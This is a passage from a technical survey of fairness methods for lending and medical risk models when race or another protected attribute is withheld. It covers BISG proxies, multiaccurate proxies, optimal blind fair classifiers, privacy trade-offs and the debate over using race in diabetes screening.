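The usual method in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which came out of research on racial disparities in health care. It uses two kinds of census figures: the racial mix of people with a given surname s, and the share of each racial group that lives in a given area g. Bayes' rule combines them:

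P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ_r′ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′).

Suppose that 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white. The applicant lives in an area that is home to 3 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 white Americans. The probability that the applicant is Black is then (0.4 × 3)/(0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1), or 67%.

The formula assumes that surname and area are unrelated among people of the same race, which is only roughly true. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2024) points out that the census category "Asian" covers groups with different surnames who tend to live in different places, so knowing that an Asian American has the surname Gupta gives some information about where they live.

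Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested a version that also uses first names. They applied it to 1.85 million North Carolina voters, whose registration records include self-reported race, and gave each voter the most likely label. About 81% of the labels were right, but the method labelled only 65% of Black voters as Black and mislabelled 32% of them as white. Insurers may soon use such estimates too, because draft rules in Colorado and guidance in New York contemplate them for testing whether prices discriminate.

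### Why audits by proxy go wrong

In the worked example, suppose the lender approves everyone with a long credit history. The true approval rates are 0.80 in group Z = 0 and 0.40 in group Z = 1. An auditor who knows only credit history can calculate that the probability of belonging to group Z = 1 is 1/3 for an applicant with a long history and 3/4 for one with a short history. If the auditor rounds these probabilities, everyone with a long history is assigned to group Z = 0 and everyone with a short history to group Z = 1. The auditor would then report approval rates of 1 and 0, a gap of 100 percentage points instead of the true 40.

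Keeping the probabilities avoids this, because each applicant counts partly towards each group. Out of 100 applicants, the 60 with long histories count as 20 members of group Z = 1 and the 40 with short histories count as 30. The estimated approval rate is 20/(20 + 30) = 0.40, which is exactly right.

*Fairness Under Unawareness* explains why rounding tends to exaggerate gaps. Members of a disadvantaged group who live in richer areas are more likely to get loans, and they are also the ones a location-based estimate will misclassify. In about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, rounding overstated the racial gaps in approval. The error generally grew with the probability required to assign a race, and a cut-off of 0.9 also excluded 63% of the applications.

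Rounding can also hide a gap. If half of all applicants have long histories, and a minority makes up 10% of those applicants and 40% of the rest, then every applicant is more likely to belong to the majority. Rounding therefore puts everyone in the majority, and any rule passes the audit. Yet a lender that approves only applicants with long histories would accept 60% of the majority and 20% of the minority. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves with counterexamples that demographic parity between the most likely groups does not guarantee parity between the real ones.

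Weighting by probabilities still misses any gap between people who look alike to the auditor, as it did with default rates earlier. The approval rates in the worked example were correct because the auditor used the same feature as the lender, but BISG leaves out income, debts and many other things a lender considers. Suppose a lender approves 80% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants, whatever their name or address. Half of the applicants have a BISG probability of 0.2 of being Black, and half have 0.8. Approval rates in these halves are 74% and 56%. Weighting by the probabilities gives approval rates of 70.4% for white applicants and 59.6% for Black applicants, a gap of about 11 points when the real gap is 30.

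In this case, a straight line gives the true gap. Approval falls by 18 points as the probability of being Black rises by 60 points, which implies a fall of 30 points between probabilities of 0 and 1. The calculation works only if name and address have no effect on approval except through race. McCartan and colleagues build a more flexible method on a weaker assumption, that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race, area and other recorded characteristics. They tested it on party registration in North Carolina, where the true gap between Black and white voters in registering as Democrats is 54.6 points. A standard BISG estimate was 24.1 points, and their method's estimate was 48.5.

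In *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025), Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, who all work for the software company Stratyfy, apply the straight-line version to lending. They suggest leaving out address, because local incomes probably affect approval directly. In a test based on 2023 mortgage applications from Los Angeles, their approach reduced the typical error in the ratio of Black to white approval rates from 10.6 points to 2.2. They also adjusted the race probabilities for applicants' incomes, so the regression accounts for only part of the gain.

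Labelling errors can bias an estimated disparity upward and downward at once. Xin and colleagues assigned each North Carolina voter the average car insurance premium for their postal area, age and gender. Premiums averaged $2.66 a month more for Black voters than for white voters when grouped by reported race. Random mislabelling would have shrunk this gap to about $1.71, because white voters labelled as Black lower the average for that label. The gap under the estimated labels was instead $3.42. Premiums and labels both depended on where people lived, and presumably many of the Black voters labelled as white lived in mainly white areas with cheaper insurance.

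### What makes a proxy good enough

Diana and colleagues start from an identity that allows a probability to replace group membership. Let h be 1 for people whom a model approves and 0 for everyone else. The approval rate in group Z = 1 is

P(h = 1 | Z = 1) = P(h = 1 and Z = 1) / P(Z = 1) = E[Z × h] / E[Z].

The last step holds because Z × h equals 1 only for approved members of the group. The expression still makes sense if Z is a fraction, so a proxy ẑ with values such as 1/3 and 3/4 can replace Z, as it did in the calculation above that gave 0.40.

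A team that trains the proxy doesn't know which model another team will end up with. The proxy therefore has to work for every model in some large collection, such as all linear classifiers that use V. For demographic parity, it is good enough if

|E[Z × h]/E[Z] − E[ẑ × h]/E[ẑ]| ≤ α for every h in the collection.

If the proxy's average matches the group's true share of the population, the condition simplifies to

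|E[h × (Z − ẑ)]| ≤ α × P(Z = 1).

This is multiaccuracy, which requires near-zero average error on every set in a collection. Here the outcome is Z, the prediction is ẑ, and each set contains the people whom one possible model would approve. If a model equalises approval rates as measured by the proxy, the true gap between two groups is at most 2α, because the estimate for each group may be off by up to α.

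The condition is much easier to meet than guessing people's groups correctly. If V carried no information about Z and the groups were equally large, a proxy of 0.5 for everyone would meet it exactly, even though it couldn't identify anyone's group. A proxy also needs to be right on average only over sets of people that the later models can distinguish. If those models use length of credit history but not postal area, the proxy can be too high in some areas and too low in others, as long as the errors cancel out at each length of history.

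For parity, the true probability P(Z = 1 | V) is always a perfect proxy, because a blind model treats everyone with the same features alike. In practice, the first team has to estimate this probability and may restrict itself to a formula too simple to match it.

### Why equal error rates are harder

Diana and colleagues focus on equal error rates, meaning that a model should be wrong equally often in each group. Let M be 1 if the model is wrong about a person and 0 if not. The error rate in group Z = 1 is E[Z × M]/E[Z], and replacing Z with a good proxy should give nearly the same value. The relevant sets are now the people each model gets wrong, and whether a person belongs to one of these sets depends on Y as well as V.

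In the worked example, the lender that approves applicants with long histories is wrong about those with long histories who default and those with short histories who would repay. Its true error rate is 0.22 in group Z = 0 and 0.44 in group Z = 1. Estimating these rates from the probabilities that Z = 1, which are 1/3 for long histories and 3/4 for short ones, gives 0.232 and 0.428. This slightly understates the gap, at 0.197 instead of 0.22. The estimates are off because group Z = 1 has a higher risk of default at each length of history. Its members make up a third of applicants with long histories but half of those who default, and three quarters of applicants with short histories but only 72% of those who would repay.

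Changing the proxy doesn't solve the problem. Proxy values of 0.31 and 0.78 would give the right error rates for this lender, but they would put the default rate of group Z = 1 at 0.28 instead of 0.32. A lender that approves everyone makes a mistake exactly when a borrower defaults, so these values would give the wrong error rate for that lender.

Diana and colleagues prove that P(Z = 1 | V) is a perfect proxy for error rates if Y and Z are independent given V. This independence holds if the features determine either the group or the outcome, as in tasks people can do almost perfectly. It doesn't hold if Z is a runtime confounder, which by definition is related to the outcome among people with the same features. Then a proxy calculated from V can support demographic parity exactly, but in general it can support equal error rates only approximately.

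Diana and colleagues also needed an algorithm that uses a model's mistakes only during training. Earlier algorithms such as Multiaccuracy Boost correct a prediction using sets identified from a person's features, but nobody can tell in advance whether a model will be wrong about a new person.

### The training algorithm

Their algorithm is a contest between a learner, which adjusts the proxy, and an auditor, which searches for a model that exposes the proxy's errors. The version that they ran works as follows:

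1. Calculate ẑ for everyone in the training data.
2. Give each person a score of (Z − ẑ) × (1 − 2Y). Fit a linear regression that predicts the scores from V, and turn it into a classifier that outputs 1 where the predicted score is positive.
3. Compare this classifier with its opposite, and keep the one whose mistakes reveal the larger discrepancy between Z and ẑ.
4. Adjust the proxy to reduce that discrepancy, along with any difference between the proxy's average and the group's true share. Include a small penalty for the squared error (Z − ẑ)².
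5. Return to step 1, for 300 rounds in all.

The score in step 2 is the amount a classifier adds to the discrepancy by outputting 1 instead of 0 for a person. If Y is 0, outputting 1 is a mistake and adds Z − ẑ. If Y is 1, outputting 1 avoids a mistake and subtracts Z − ẑ.

Diana and colleagues prove their result for a more careful version, which averages the proxies from all the rounds. The average is a good proxy if some formula of the allowed type is a perfect proxy and the auditor always finds the worst model. The worked example shows that a perfect proxy may not exist. Finding the worst model exactly is also generally too hard for a computer, so step 2 uses a regression.

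The mistakes also depend on what the later models predict, so the first team needs outcomes for tasks like the ones other teams will work on. With enough sample tasks, the guarantee extends to most new tasks of the same kind. A team with no recorded outcomes can instead protect against every outcome that a limited class of formulas could generate, but must then satisfy many more conditions.

To use the finished proxy, the second team makes two copies of each record, labels one as group Z = 1 with weight ẑ and the other as group Z = 0 with weight 1 − ẑ, and runs standard software for fair training. In the worked example, an applicant with a short history would get weight 3/4 in group Z = 1 and 1/4 in group Z = 0. The resulting model takes only V as input, so the proxy isn't needed after training.

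### Results on census data

Diana and colleagues tested the method on six prediction tasks using census survey data from New York State, such as whether a person earned more than $50,000 or commuted for more than 20 minutes. They looked at gaps by race, sex and age. They trained linear models to be as accurate as possible while keeping the difference in error rates between two groups below a series of limits. For comparison, they trained the same models with the true attribute, with a yes-or-no guess from a logistic regression, and with an ordinary linear regression that estimated Z without an auditor.

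The multiaccurate proxy did well on the income data, which covered 101,270 people. With age as the attribute, it performed almost exactly as well as the true attribute. Both could bring the error gap close to zero, at an overall error of just under 0.29, compared with 0.25 when a gap of 0.05 was allowed. The two simpler proxies couldn't get the gap below about 0.01. With race, the multiaccurate proxy led to a gap about 0.003 larger than the true attribute did, and an overall error about 0.01 higher. With sex, its smallest gap was about 0.007 larger than the true attribute's. The yes-or-no guess achieved a smaller gap for sex than the multiaccurate proxy, but its models were considerably less accurate.

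The proxies did less well on other tasks. When the models predicted long commutes, using the true attribute could nearly eliminate the error gap between men and women. The smallest gap was 0.016 with the multiaccurate proxy, 0.018 with the yes-or-no guess and 0.012 with ordinary regression, so the auditor had made things slightly worse. All three proxies also failed for employment by sex. In several other tests the models had almost no gap to begin with, so it is hard to judge whether the proxy worked. Ordinary regression did well often enough that a team with little time might reasonably start there.

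Diana and colleagues point out that every failure was visible in the training data. They recommend training one model with the proxy and another with the true attribute, then discarding the proxy if the two perform differently. This is sensible, but it requires having Z and Y for the same people. If the first team has outcomes for the actual task, it could train the fair model itself.

The guarantees also assume that both teams' data come from the same population. Runtime confounding can break this assumption even within a single company. Suppose the first team calculates the proxy from the past borrowers in the worked example, among whom group Z = 1 is under-represented. The proxy is then 0.2 for long histories and 0.6 for short ones, instead of 0.33 and 0.75. If the second team applies this proxy to all applicants, it will estimate that approving applicants with long histories accepts 33%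 of group Z = 1, when the real figure is 40%. The second team cannot detect the error, and Diana and colleagues therefore call proxies a second-best solution, for use only when collecting the attribute is impossible.

### Limits on the error for the true groups

The upper bound from Bharti and colleagues, introduced earlier, also relies on a proxy, in this case a yes-or-no guess about each person's group. It follows from splitting the model's average error on the true group into two parts. Let g be 1 for members of the true group, ĝ be 1 for members of the guessed group, and h now be the predicted risk. Then

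E[g × (Y − h)] = E[ĝ × (Y − h)] + E[(g − ĝ) × (Y − h)].

An analyst can measure the first term on the right. The second term involves only the share e of people whom the guess misclassifies, and no prediction can be off by more than 1, so its size is at most e. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality also limits its size to √(e × the model's mean squared error). The smaller of the two limits applies.

In the worked example, the bound was 0.22, while the true error was 0.021. The bound is so loose because it allows for the worst case, in which the model's largest errors all fall on misclassified people and all count in the direction that increases the true error most. In this example, the errors mostly cancel out.

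The limits given earlier for income and chest X-rays came from decision trees before and after Bharti and colleagues adjusted them to be multicalibrated on the guessed groups. The table adds a third task, predicting public health insurance from Californian census records, and shows which attribute each model lacked.

| Prediction | Attribute withheld | Limit before adjustment | Limit after adjustment |
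|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Race | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Public health insurance | Sex | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Fluid around the lungs | Race and sex | 0.42 | 0.13 |

The guesses were fairly accurate. In the insurance data, a feature recording whether a person had given birth in the past year helped to identify women. But the share of people misclassified makes guesses about small groups look better than they are. The guess for Black women in the income data was wrong for only 2.7% of people, but since Black women make up roughly 3% of Californians, guessing that nobody belonged to the group would have been wrong about as often.

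The adjustment also helped only because the decision trees were badly calibrated. On the X-rays, a logistic regression and a neural network trained directly on the images had limits of 0.11 and 0.12 without any adjustment, both better than the adjusted decision tree's limit. None of the models in the study had a multiaccuracy problem for the adjustment to fix. An organisation that wants a stronger guarantee would probably gain more from choosing a better model than from adjusting the one it has.

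### Does a proxy bring back the withheld attribute?

One objection to a proxy is that it gives people a version of Z, which the law or the organisation withheld from them for a reason. This objection is fairly weak for the finished model, because the proxy is a function of V and so contains no information beyond the model's inputs. The second team uses the proxy only to set weights during training, which puts the method in the same disputed legal position as other uses of race in training. Bharti and colleagues add that ordinary models often learn sensitive attributes indirectly, and that careful use of a proxy can limit the damage.

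The objection is stronger when applied to the people who hold the proxy. A credit team without racial data can't easily build a tool that estimates race from a loan application, and this arrangement gives it one. An employee could use the tool to turn away applicants who are probably Black. Regulation B still prohibits this kind of intentional proxy. Diana and colleagues acknowledge that proxies could serve explicit discrimination, and they want organisations to use them only to enforce and check fairness.

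A multiaccurate proxy could reveal less than BISG does, since it has to be right about large sets of people, not individuals. But the algorithm's penalty for squared error pulls each estimate towards the person's true probability of belonging to the group. The theory doesn't require this penalty, so a team worried about privacy could drop it, though Diana and colleagues found that it helped in practice.

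A company that holds Z may not need to share a proxy. Its compliance department could test each proposed model against the real data and report only the error rates by group. Researchers have also designed cryptographic methods that let a company train a fair model while a third party or the customers hold the attribute. A proxy is most useful to an organisation that can't get such help, for example a car lender that borrows one from a mortgage lender. But the car lender would also have the most reason to doubt that the proxy suits its own applicants, and it would have no data to check this.

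## 2018 to 2026: the most accurate fair predictor that never sees the attribute

Measuring how much accuracy a blind rule has to lose under parity requires the most accurate blind rule that satisfies parity, which Lipton and colleagues didn't include in their experiments. Menon and Williamson (2018) worked out the form of this rule for yes-or-no decisions in *The cost of fairness in binary classification*. Later papers did the same for numerical predictions, for several protected attributes at once, and for decisions with more than two options.

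### A cut-off that moves with the probability of group membership

Suppose a lender wants to approve applicants whose risk of default is below some cut-off t. Let a(v) be the share of applicants with features v that it approves, and ν(v) the best blind prediction of their risk. Let π(v) be the probability that an applicant with features v belongs to group Z = 1, and s that group's share of all applicants. Without a fairness constraint, the lender maximises

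E[a(V) × (t − ν(V))].

The approval rate is E[a(V)π(V)]/s in group Z = 1 and E[a(V)(1 − π(V))]/(1 − s) in group Z = 0. Subtracting one from the other gives the gap between them:

E[a(V) × (π(V) − s)] / (s(1 − s)).

Demographic parity requires this to be zero. The standard way to handle such a constraint is a Lagrange multiplier λ, which puts a price on the gap. The lender then maximises

E[a(V) × (t − ν(V) + λ(π(V) − s))].

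It can now decide about each v separately, and it should approve an applicant if

ν(v) < t + λ(π(v) − s).

A positive λ raises the cut-off for applicants whose features make them more likely than average to belong to group Z = 1, and lowers it for those who are less likely. The lender increases λ until the approval rates match, using a lottery if many applicants are exactly at the cut-off. Menon and Williamson prove a more general version of this result that also covers approximate parity.

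If the model can use Z, π(v) is always 0 or 1, and the formula reduces to one fixed cut-off for each group. These cut-offs are t − λs and t + λ(1 − s), so the smaller group's cut-off moves further from t. *Fairness guarantee in multi-class classification* (2021) likewise finds a shift inversely proportional to the group's size.

A blind rule has to use π(v), a proxy for the attribute, instead. The lender can train one model to predict the outcome from V and another to predict the group from V, then combine them with the formula. Changing λ later doesn't require retraining either model. The preprint of the paper, *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017), tested this on German credit data with age as the protected attribute. The method was generally competitive with Zafar's and had a lower error when the fairness requirement was strict.

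### Parity with one feature, and with two

In the worked example, a blind lender can reach parity only by ignoring credit history. The same is true of any single yes-or-no feature correlated with the group, because π(V) − s averages to zero over the population.

A lender that ignores credit history doesn't always have to choose applicants by lottery. Suppose a repaid loan earns 1 and a default loses 2, so lending is worthwhile when the risk of default is at most one in three. Since π is 1/3 for long histories and 3/4 for short ones, and s is 1/2, the cut-off is 1/3 − λ/6 for long histories and 1/3 + λ/4 for short ones. The lender therefore approves everybody for any λ between 0.17 and 1.2. It earns 77 − (2 × 23) = 31, compared with 36 if it lends only to the 60 applicants with long histories.

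By Menon and Williamson's formula, when the rule involves no lottery, this loss is the distance between each person's risk and the cut-off, averaged over everyone, with zero for people whose decision stays the same. Here parity changes the decision for 40 applicants whose risk of 0.375 is only 0.042 above the cut-off, so the loss is fairly small.

In an extended version of the example, the lender also sees whether each applicant lives in the north or south of the city. Whatever their credit history, 80% of group Z = 0 and 20% of group Z = 1 live in the north. Within each group, applicants with the same history default at the same rate in the north and the south. The lender has money for 60 loans and must approve 60% of each group. The table gives the lender's best blind rule.

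| Credit history | Part of city | Applicants | Probability of group Z = 1 | Average risk | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | North | 36 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 66% |
| Long | South | 24 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 100% |
| Short | North | 14 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0% |
| Short | South | 26 | 0.92 | 0.39 | 47% |

The lender can expect 11.5 defaults, almost as few as the 11 under separate cut-offs and well below the 13.8 under a lottery. But the rule achieves this by favouring people who live in the south. In group Z = 1, an applicant with a long history who lives in the north has a risk of 0.20 and a 34% chance of refusal, while one with a short history who lives in the south has a risk of 0.40 and a 47% chance of getting a loan. Lipton and colleagues found this kind of reordering in Zafar's classifier, and this example shows that the most accurate blind rule can produce it too.

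### Numerical predictions

A lender that sets interest rates needs a predicted risk for each applicant, and parity then requires the predictions to have the same distribution in every group. If the model may use Z, a known method is to find the applicant's rank within their own group, look up the prediction at that rank in each group, and average these predictions, weighted by group size.

Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, solve the blind case for two groups. Their solution uses two numbers for each person. One is h, the best blind prediction. The other, d, measures how strongly the features point to one group:

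d(v) = P(Z = 1 | v)/P(Z = 1) − P(Z = 0 | v)/P(Z = 0).

People whose features point to neither group (d = 0) keep their original prediction. The method matches the others in pairs, one with features over-represented in group Z = 1 and one with features over-represented in group Z = 0. Both members of a pair receive the same prediction,

m = (h₁/|d₁| + h₂/|d₂|) / (1/|d₁| + 1/|d₂|),

which lies closer to the original prediction of the person whose features reveal less about their group. The best matching makes the total of (h₁ − h₂)²/(|d₁| + |d₂|) as small as possible. Mathematicians call this an optimal transport problem, since it resembles moving one pile of sand onto another as cheaply as possible. Unlike the recipe that uses Z, it has no general formula as a solution.

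The original worked example has only one possible match. Long credit histories have h = 0.133 and d = −0.67, short ones have h = 0.375 and d = 1, and m is 0.23. This is the overall average risk, so the predictor again ignores credit history.

Divol and Gaucher also prove that if the best blind prediction violates parity and no features reveal the group for certain, then every blind predictor that satisfies parity reverses or erases some differences between members of the same group. If a predictor kept everyone in order within each group, one could recover the original predictions from the new ones with a separate conversion table for each group. But any set of features can belong to someone in either group, so the two tables would have to be the same, and the original predictions would already have satisfied parity.

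Without a fairness constraint, a lender can turn good risk predictions into good decisions by applying a cut-off. The same works under parity if the lender may use Z. For a blind lender, it works only under a condition that Divol and Gaucher call nestedness, which requires that anyone the best fair rule rejects at one standard is also rejected by the best fair rule at any stricter standard. Nestedness can fail because λ and the weight on group membership both change with the standard. When it fails, applying a cut-off to the best fair predictions gives worse decisions at some standards than the best fair rule for those standards. A lender might then need one model for interest rates and another for approvals.

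### Post-processing with unlabelled data

Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan (2024), in *Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing*, offer a practical way to approximate the best blind predictor, for any number of groups. Their method adjusts an existing model:

1. Using records that include Y and Z, fit one model of the outcome and another of the probability of belonging to each group, both from V alone.
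2. Replace the continuous range of predictions with a grid, such as 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1.
3. Give each combination of grid value and group a weight w, starting at zero.
4. Take a person for whom only V is known, calculate how likely the current rule is to give them each grid value, and adjust the weights to reduce the estimated gap between groups. Repeat with many people.

For a person with features v, the chance of receiving the grid value y is proportional to

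exp(β × [Σ_z w(y, z) × (1 − P(Z = z | v)/P(Z = z)) − (ν(v) − y)²]),

where a larger β makes the choice less random. When every w is zero, the rule favours the grid value closest to the ordinary prediction. The weights then make a value less likely for people whose features suggest a group that already receives it too often.

Step 4 needs no outcomes or group labels because it uses the models from step 1 instead. A lender could therefore use data on recent applicants whose loans are still running, or on applicants it refused. Chzhen, Hebiri and colleagues used unlabelled data in 2019 to set a separate cut-off for each group, but the 2024 method doesn't need Z at decision time. Its drawback is that it may give different predictions to two applicants with identical features.

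If the models from step 1 were perfect, both the remaining gap and the excess error would shrink in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of unlabelled people. Errors in the group model add to the bound on the gap, and they add more for small groups because the formula divides by P(Z = z). For a group that makes up 5% of the population, an error of 0.01 in the estimated probability becomes 0.2 after this division.

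The researchers predicted law students' grades and communities' rates of violent crime, with ethnicity as the withheld attribute. Their method did as well as or better than an earlier one by Alekh Agarwal and colleagues. Neither method uses ethnicity at decision time, so the comparison doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by withholding it.

### Several attributes and many options

A classifier can have equal selection rates across races and across sexes even if it selects only Black women and white men. Yang, Huang and Chang (2025), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*, treat each combination of attributes as a separate group. The best blind cut-off then depends on a weighted sum of the probabilities of belonging to each group. With five racial categories, two sexes and three age bands, the lender has to estimate probabilities for 30 groups.

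Some decisions have more than two options, as when a welfare agency chooses among several programmes. For demographic parity, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, show that the best blind classifier picks the option i with the highest score

P(Y = i | v) + Σ_z λ(i, z) × (1 − P(Z = z | v)/P(Z = z)).

With two options and two groups, this is the same moving cut-off as before. Their theorem, unlike Divol and Gaucher's, also covers populations with only a few types of people, such as the one in the worked example.

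*Beyond Adult and COMPAS* (Alghamdi, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) had already introduced a method for predictions with more than two possible outcomes that estimates group membership when the classifier can't use it. The method looks for the fair classifier whose outputs are closest to those of an existing model, and this may not be the most accurate fair classifier. Alghamdi, Hsu and colleagues tested it on data that included more than a million records from Brazil's national school exam.

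### How much accuracy blindness costs

The gap between blind and aware predictors (those that may use Z) depends on the data and on the decision, so the theorems give no single figure for it. The table shows, per 100 applicants, how much the gap varies even within the worked example.

| Measure | Aware, no parity | Blind, no parity | Aware, parity | Blind, parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings, if a repaid loan earns 1 and a default loses 2 | 37 | 36 | 32 | 31 |
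| Defaults on 60 loans | 8 | 8 | 11 | 13.8 |
| Defaults on 60 loans, with part of city as an extra feature | 8 | 8 | 11 | 11.5 |
| Mean squared error of predicted risk | 0.1610 | 0.1631 | 0.1715 | 0.1771 |

Blindness to the group lowers the lender's earnings by 1, with or without parity. On the other measures, the loss from blindness is larger under parity, though a feature that reveals the group recovers most of it. A blind lender under parity therefore has a reason to collect such features, which a cautious lender would drop.

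The clearest gap measured in real data is still the one Lipton and colleagues found in census data in 2018. The optimal blind rule would probably narrow it.

Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, estimate the lowest error that any classifier could achieve at each level of disparity. They need only each person's group and estimated probability of the outcome, not the features. The limit they estimate is for classifiers that may use Z, so no blind classifier can beat it, but a blind classifier may be unable to reach it, as with the 11 defaults in the second row of the table.

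### The extra price of privacy

A lender without racial data could ask a regulator that has it to help train a fair model. The finished model might reveal individual customers' race to the lender. Encrypting the data during training doesn't prevent this, because some models, such as support vector machines, contain training records.

*Differentially Private Fair Learning* (Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues, 2019) therefore requires differential privacy for the attribute, which means that changing one person's recorded race would hardly change the probability that training produces any particular model. Training adds random noise to achieve this, which makes the model less accurate and less fair. The lender may still learn general patterns, such as which postal areas are mostly Black.

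The researchers aim for equal error rates and prove bounds on the damage. Write δ for a quantity that shrinks with more data and grows with stricter privacy or smaller groups. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their blind algorithm has

- excess error of at most B × δ,
- disparity of at most 1/B + δ,

where B is a setting the analyst chooses. If the classifier may use Z and only has to equalise false positive rates, both bounds become 2δ for two groups.

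With δ = 0.01, the aware algorithm's bounds on excess error and disparity are both 0.02. With B = 10, the blind algorithm's bounds are 0.10 and 0.11. Lowering its disparity bound to 0.02 would require B = 100, which would raise the bound on excess error to 1 and so guarantee nothing about accuracy. Without privacy, a larger B only makes training slower, so this three-way conflict between accuracy, fairness and privacy is new.

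More data also helps the blind algorithm less than the aware one. Since δ shrinks like one over the square root of the sample size, cutting both bounds to a tenth takes 100 times as much data for the aware algorithm and about 10,000 times as much for the blind algorithm with the best choice of B.

These are upper bounds, so a better blind algorithm might exist. But Jagielski and colleagues show that changing one person's attribute can shift the error of the best fair classifier much more when it is blind. Estimating this error privately then takes more noise, so at least part of the blind algorithm's disadvantage seems to come from blindness itself.

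### What the theorems assume

The optimality results hold when ν(v) and π(v) are known, but a lender has to estimate both. An error in π(v) can leave a gap in approval rates even if the predictions of default are perfect. Separate cut-offs avoid this problem because the lender can see each applicant's group.

The results also assume a stable population. In the example with two parts of the city, suppose neighbourhoods become more mixed, so that 70% of group Z = 0 and 30% of group Z = 1 live in the north. If the lender keeps its old rule, it will approve 64% of group Z = 0 and 56% of group Z = 1. With separate cut-offs, it would still approve 60% of each group, because nobody's credit history has changed. A blind lender therefore needs fresh data on Z to keep checking how its features relate to the group.

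Finally, the theorems assume the recorded outcomes are correct. If past decisions distorted them, a rule trained for demographic parity still equalises approval rates, because that constraint involves only V and Z, but it approves the wrong people. A rule trained for equal error rates can also fail to equalise them, since those rates depend on Y. The remedy for demographic parity is fairly simple when Z is a runtime confounder. The lender can estimate ν(v) with the doubly robust method and π(v) from all applicants, including those it refused, and put both into the formula for the moving cut-off.

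## Whether to withhold the attribute at all, debated from 2018 to 2026

The methods covered so far assume that a model can't use Z when it makes decisions. Some researchers think this rule is a mistake. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2018) argues that we should judge a fairness rule by its effects on people, and that formal rules such as blindness often do badly on that test. In its college admissions example, a college that follows popular fairness rules ends up with a class both less diverse and less well prepared than one it could have admitted.

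### Diabetes screening without race

Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, make the case with the example of diabetes screening. Screening takes time and money, so doctors recommend it only for people whose risk is above about 1.5%. They used a US health survey of about 18,000 adults to predict that risk from age and body mass index (BMI), with and without race and ethnicity.

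At the same age and BMI, Asian, Black and Hispanic Americans are more likely to have diabetes than White Americans. A race-blind model averages over the groups, so it underestimates the risk for the first three and overestimates it for White Americans. It predicts a 1.15% risk for a 30-year-old Asian patient with a BMI of 21.5, when the true figure is close to 2%. It predicts 1.9% for a 40-year-old White patient with a BMI of 20.5, when the true figure is 1.3%. As a result, it screens the White patient, who doesn't need the test, and misses the Asian patient, who does. Under the blind model, nearly 14% of all Asian patients don't get a screening they should expect to benefit from, while about 9% of all White patients get one whose drawbacks they should expect to outweigh its benefits.

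Here, overstating and understating risk both hurt the patient, so withholding the attribute can leave both groups worse off. In lending, by contrast, understating a group's risk can help its members.

More features don't necessarily solve the problem. In *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023) added family history, waist size, income, health insurance and several other factors to the blind model, and its errors by race persisted. According to the introduction to *When should race be used in medical algorithms*, an interview with the medical researcher James Diao, algorithms without race also underpredict colorectal cancer risk in Black patients. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues add that gender-blind scores in criminal justice tend to overestimate women's risk of reoffending, which could keep low-risk women in jail.

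### What the better predictions are worth

Coots and colleagues then asked how much patients would gain from a model that uses race. They set the cost of screening at 1 and the benefit of detecting diabetes at 70, so screening someone with risk r is worth 70r − 1. For the Asian patient above, that is 70 × 0.02 − 1 = 0.4, and for the White patient it is 70 × 0.013 − 1 = −0.09. If a screening costs $100, the blind model's mistakes cost the Asian patient $40 and the White patient $9.

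Most patients lose nothing, because their recommendation stays the same.

| Group | Same recommendation with or without race | Average gain per person from using race, if a screening costs $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 84% | $7.70 |
| White | 93% | $1.60 |
| Hispanic | 96% | $0.05 |
| Black | 97% | $0.04 |

The gains are small because recommendations change only for people near the cut-off, where screening is worth about as much as not screening. Likewise, the lender in the worked example earns 37 per 100 applicants with Z and 36 without it, because the ten applicants it newly approves have a risk of 0.30, just under its limit of one in three.

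The pattern held for other diseases. In *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025) made race-blind versions of established risk scores for heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. They averaged each person's predicted risk across racial groups, weighting each group by its share of people with the same other features. At least 95% of people received the same recommendation with or without race. For heart disease, the race-blind score added as much benefit as correctly treating 388 more people in every 10,000 with no downside, and using race added the equivalent of two more. The researchers assumed that the original scores were accurate, which probably favours using race.

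*Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) reports similar results from the records of 477,558 patients. A diabetes model without ethnicity underestimated risk for Asian and Black patients. But the loss of benefit for Asian patients was small, at 32 compared with a score of 9,435 for the model with ethnicity.

Using race matters more when treatment is rationed. Doctors normally recommend statins, which lower cholesterol, when the risk of heart disease is above 7.5%. If there were only enough for the quarter of people with a risk above 12%, someone wrongly placed just below 12% would miss a treatment well worth having. Using race would then give Black patients an additional benefit of about 80 per 10,000, compared with 533 from the blind score. The case against blind scores is therefore stronger for organ transplants, or for loans from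 a lender with limited funds, than for a test that anybody can have.

### Group-balance

Annie Liang, Jay Lu, Xiaosheng Mu and Kyohei Okumura (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, work out when banning the attribute is a bad idea whatever one's view of fairness. They define a group's error as the average loss from decisions about its members, and they consider every policymaker who would welcome a change that lowers both groups' errors and narrows the gap between them. Some of these policymakers care mainly about the total error, some about the worse-off group and some about the gap.

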